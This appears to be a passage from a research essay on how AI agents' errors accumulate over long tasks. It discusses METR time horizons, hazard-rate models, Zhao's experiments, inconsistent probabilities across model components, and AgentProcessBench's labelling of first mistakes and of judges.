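METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses mostly software tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

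In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each agent has a *half-life*. An agent's *hazard* is the rate at which it fails at a given point in a task, if it has not failed already. If the hazard is constant, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 2^(−t/h). The half-life h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the formula p^T with minutes in place of steps.

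METR's first results fitted a constant hazard model poorly. Under that model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time would be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a ratio of four to six.

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a *Weibull curve*:

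success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for the models, significantly below 1 in every case, and at 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values would imply for an agent or a person with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Shape k | 80% success at | 99% success at | Success on a 48-hour task |
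|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 34 minutes | Half a second | 31% |

The half-second in the last row is hardly believable, which suggests that the Weibull curve is unreliable so far from the data. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. This is a problem for anyone building a long computation out of such tasks, because if all 1,000 parts of a plan have to succeed, each part must be far more reliable than 99%.

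Human time is also an imperfect measure of length. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily elsewhere. A hazard per human minute is therefore not a rate of mistakes per step. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) calculates that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

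### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The hazard can seem to fall as tasks get longer even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Within each kind of task the hazard is constant. Average success is 72% for one-hour tasks, 31% for seven-hour tasks and 29% for eight-hour tasks. So 28% of runs appear to fail in the first hour, but only 7% of those still going appear to fail in the eighth. The apparent hazard falls because nearly all the runs that last seven hours are on easy tasks.

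GPT-5's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026) proves a formal version of this observation in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability q as h(1/q − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls with task length. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, β is between about 0.8 and 1. Zhao shows that any such curve with β of at most 1 can be produced by a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or by a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise. Measuring the curve more precisely would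 therefore not reveal which explanation is right.

Running each task more than once provides the missing information. If every task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because squaring 2^(−t/h) gives 2^(−2t/h). In the example above, both chances are 56%. If the hazard rises during a task, two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success, and if it falls, they are less likely.

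Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, looking most closely at models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the first data release, all five of these models showed signs of a rising hazard. In the second release, nine of the ten models showed such signs in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed by having people complete them. The main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

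The test also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the data can suggest a rising hazard even when the hazard within each run is constant. Zhao proves that the final results of runs usually can't show that this assumption is false, however many runs there are.

### The same steps in a longer task

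Zhao therefore tested the assumption directly. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step had to multiply the current number by one coefficient and add another. The test used 100 pairs of tasks, each made up of a 24-step task and a 48-step task that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted every task eight times.

In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Lengthening the task caused more errors in the same 24 steps. The drop was 15.5 percentage points in this experiment and 10 to 14 points on new sets of problems. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, it was 31.5 points.

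For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer input. Lengthening the lists of coefficients added only 144 tokens to the prompt but lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points, even when the model had to produce only 24 values. Asking for 48 values instead of 24, with the lists unchanged, made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, both changes clearly lowered accuracy.

Runs were also less reliable in their second half than in their first. If the two halves had been equally reliable, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the first experiment, the actual chance was an average of 49.5 points lower than that.

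Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The error rate returned to that of a short task. A person checking a long run partway through could have a similar effect, but only by supplying a correct intermediate result. The restart also removed the model's earlier reasoning and shortened the lists, so the experiment does not show which change helped most.

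A constant hazard is therefore still a reasonable first guess for simple, repetitive tasks, but it doesn't fit METR's data well. Success on long tasks falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, perhaps because some tasks are much easier than others. But within a single run, the hazard rose in both Sinha's and Zhao's controlled experiments.

### Whether errors must compound

In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used the formula p^T to argue that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, answer that most tokens do not matter in this way. They divide a text of n tokens into k *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and n − k others, and estimate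 that

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. The second rate should approach zero as the surrounding text makes the remaining words easier to predict. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend meaningfully on distant context. How well a model predicts those tokens correlates closely with its performance on tasks, while its success on the other 91% hardly correlates at all. In the language of voting rules, most tokens have almost no influence on the result.

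With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones would be right 40% of the time. LeCun's formula gives 0.004%. But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them and is right only 0.01% of the time, so the decay is slower but still exponential. The argument holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If it grows as the square root of the text's length, the longer text has about 285 key tokens and is right 6% of the time. If it stops growing, additional length no longer reduces accuracy.

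Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis. They have not measured k and the two error rates together on any benchmark, and they describe their paper as a synthesis of other people's findings. Their case against a uniform error rate per token is convincing, but it applies less clearly to agents, whose steps may all matter. In the caffeine review, the few key decisions would include how to interpret the question and whether to exclude the largest trial.

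*Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more pessimistic model. It treats a chain of reasoning as a recursion in which every step amplifies the existing error and adds new noise, like the recursion with L above 1 in numerical analysis. In this model, making each step more accurate helps very little. If errors grow by about 10% per step, cutting the variance of the noise by a factor of ten extends the usable chain by only about 12 steps. The paper assumes this growth rather than deriving it from measurements of reasoning. The Qwen3 models that were unaffected by a history of wrong answers are evidence that errors do not always grow this way.

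### Exact checkers and human judgment

METR's standard tasks and the addition and coefficient tasks all have answers that a program can check. An exact checker makes long runs much safer, because an agent can keep trying until an attempt passes. If each attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including a right answer, and the checker never accepts a wrong one. Mistakes along the way use up computing time but do not affect the result.

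A slightly inaccurate checker loses much of this advantage. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are right, it accepts those 100 and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. On a harder task, where only 10 attempts are right, about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. Harder tasks therefore need a more accurate checker, and making more attempts does not raise the share of accepted answers that are right.

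Much work has no exact checker. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update included tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what a careful person would say.

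### Probabilities that do not fit together

Long computations often divide questions of judgment among several components, and each component can give a sensible answer while the combined answers make no sense. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of a forecasting system in which one component assigns a probability of 0.6 to a Republican victory and another assigns 0.6 to a Democratic victory, for a total of 1.2. In a real test, four specialist components each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest American AI startup to go public in 2026. None had information that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 2.5 instead of 1.

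Kotawala measured how far such answers were from the nearest set of probabilities that could all hold at once. Four language models answered 1,876 groups of related questions, and the combined answers were inconsistent in 33% to 94% of cases, depending on how the questions were related. Sets of mutually exclusive outcomes were the hardest. On 1,770 bets with known outcomes, the inconsistency caused a loss of 0.115 nats per bet (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm) under a simple rule for dividing the stakes. The loss fell to 0.006 nats when the bettors first made the probabilities consistent themselves.

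Small errors on individual questions can therefore add up to a large error when the answers are combined. If each of ten mutually exclusive explanations for a result gets a probability that is only 0.05 too high, the total is 1.5 instead of 1. Someone who checked any one of these estimates against a panel of raters would probably not object to it.

The inconsistency is easy to repair if someone has written down how the questions are related. For the four sectors, the system can lower all the estimates until they add up to 1. Alternatively, every component can answer every question and the system can average the answers, since an average of consistent forecasts is always consistent. With four components, this takes four times as much work. Three less formal remedies failed or made things worse: giving the models search results, telling them that the outcomes were mutually exclusive, and having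 another language model combine the answers.

### Finding the first mistake

People who supervise an agent need to know where a run went wrong as well as whether it failed. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs in which agents used tools such as search engines and customer databases. Two experts independently labeled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. After an agent made a mistake, they also labeled every later step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake. The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps before discussing their differences.

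The labels show that runs often succeed despite mistakes, which contradicts the assumption that every error is fatal. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Successful runs on the customer service tasks had about 13 steps, of which 8% were wrong, or roughly one per run. In failed runs on the same tasks, 48% of steps were wrong. These figures don't give a recovery rate, since a few runs may contain most of the mistakes.

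Accuracy per step can mislead. The weakest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. An agent that keeps trying after a mistake takes more wrong steps, even if it is more likely to succeed.

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same runs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labeled 81.6% of steps the same way the experts did but correctly identified the first mistake in only 65.8% of runs. A run without mistakes counted as correct if the model found none. Models tended to label too many steps helpful and had the most trouble with neutral ones, such as a search that turned up nothing. Often only later steps show whether such a search was worthwhile.

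This is a concern for debate, in which an honest opponent has to identify a wrong step. The runs averaged only about 3 to 16 steps, and a transcript of thousands would presumably be harder. However, a debater can point to any step that does not follow from the ones before it, and does not have to find the first mistake. The experts' labels are also uncertain. The experts had seen suggestions from three language models, and when a separate group labeled 100 of the runs without those suggestions, agreement with the original labels was 84%.

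### Changing the judge

Most of these experiments alter something on the model's side, such as its earlier answers or the length of its input, and leave the standard of correctness unchanged. Measuring how a slightly different judge would change the final result requires altering the standard instead.

One test by Fan and colleagues comes close. For each GAIA question, a judge model read eight runs and chose one, using its verdicts on the final answers and the individual steps. The paper gives a single upper limit of 77.4% for all the judges, so they presumably chose from the same runs.

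| Judge | Agreement with experts on GAIA steps | Selected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 48.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 53.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8% | 58.5% |

The two DeepSeek judges agreed with the experts almost equally often, but their results differed by 15 points. The judge that agreed with the experts most had the second-best result. Which steps a judge gets wrong apparently matters as much as how many. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, in which case the gap between first and second place would be three questions and could easily be chance.

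Fan and colleagues also tried telling the judges to evaluate each step on its own, instead of marking everything that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong. The share of right answers fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with the reasoning version of DeepSeek and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with the other DeepSeek judge. Both instructions are defensible, and two competent people might well choose differently.

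None of this gives a value for K, because the judges are AI models rather than people, nobody measured how far their probabilities moved, and picking one of eight finished runs involves far fewer judgments than a long computation. Each of the 200 tasks in *AgentProcessBench* has five runs, and two people labeled each run independently. Researchers who still have both sets of labels could run a better test on the same data by selecting the best run for each task twice, once with each person's labels, and counting how often the final answer changes.
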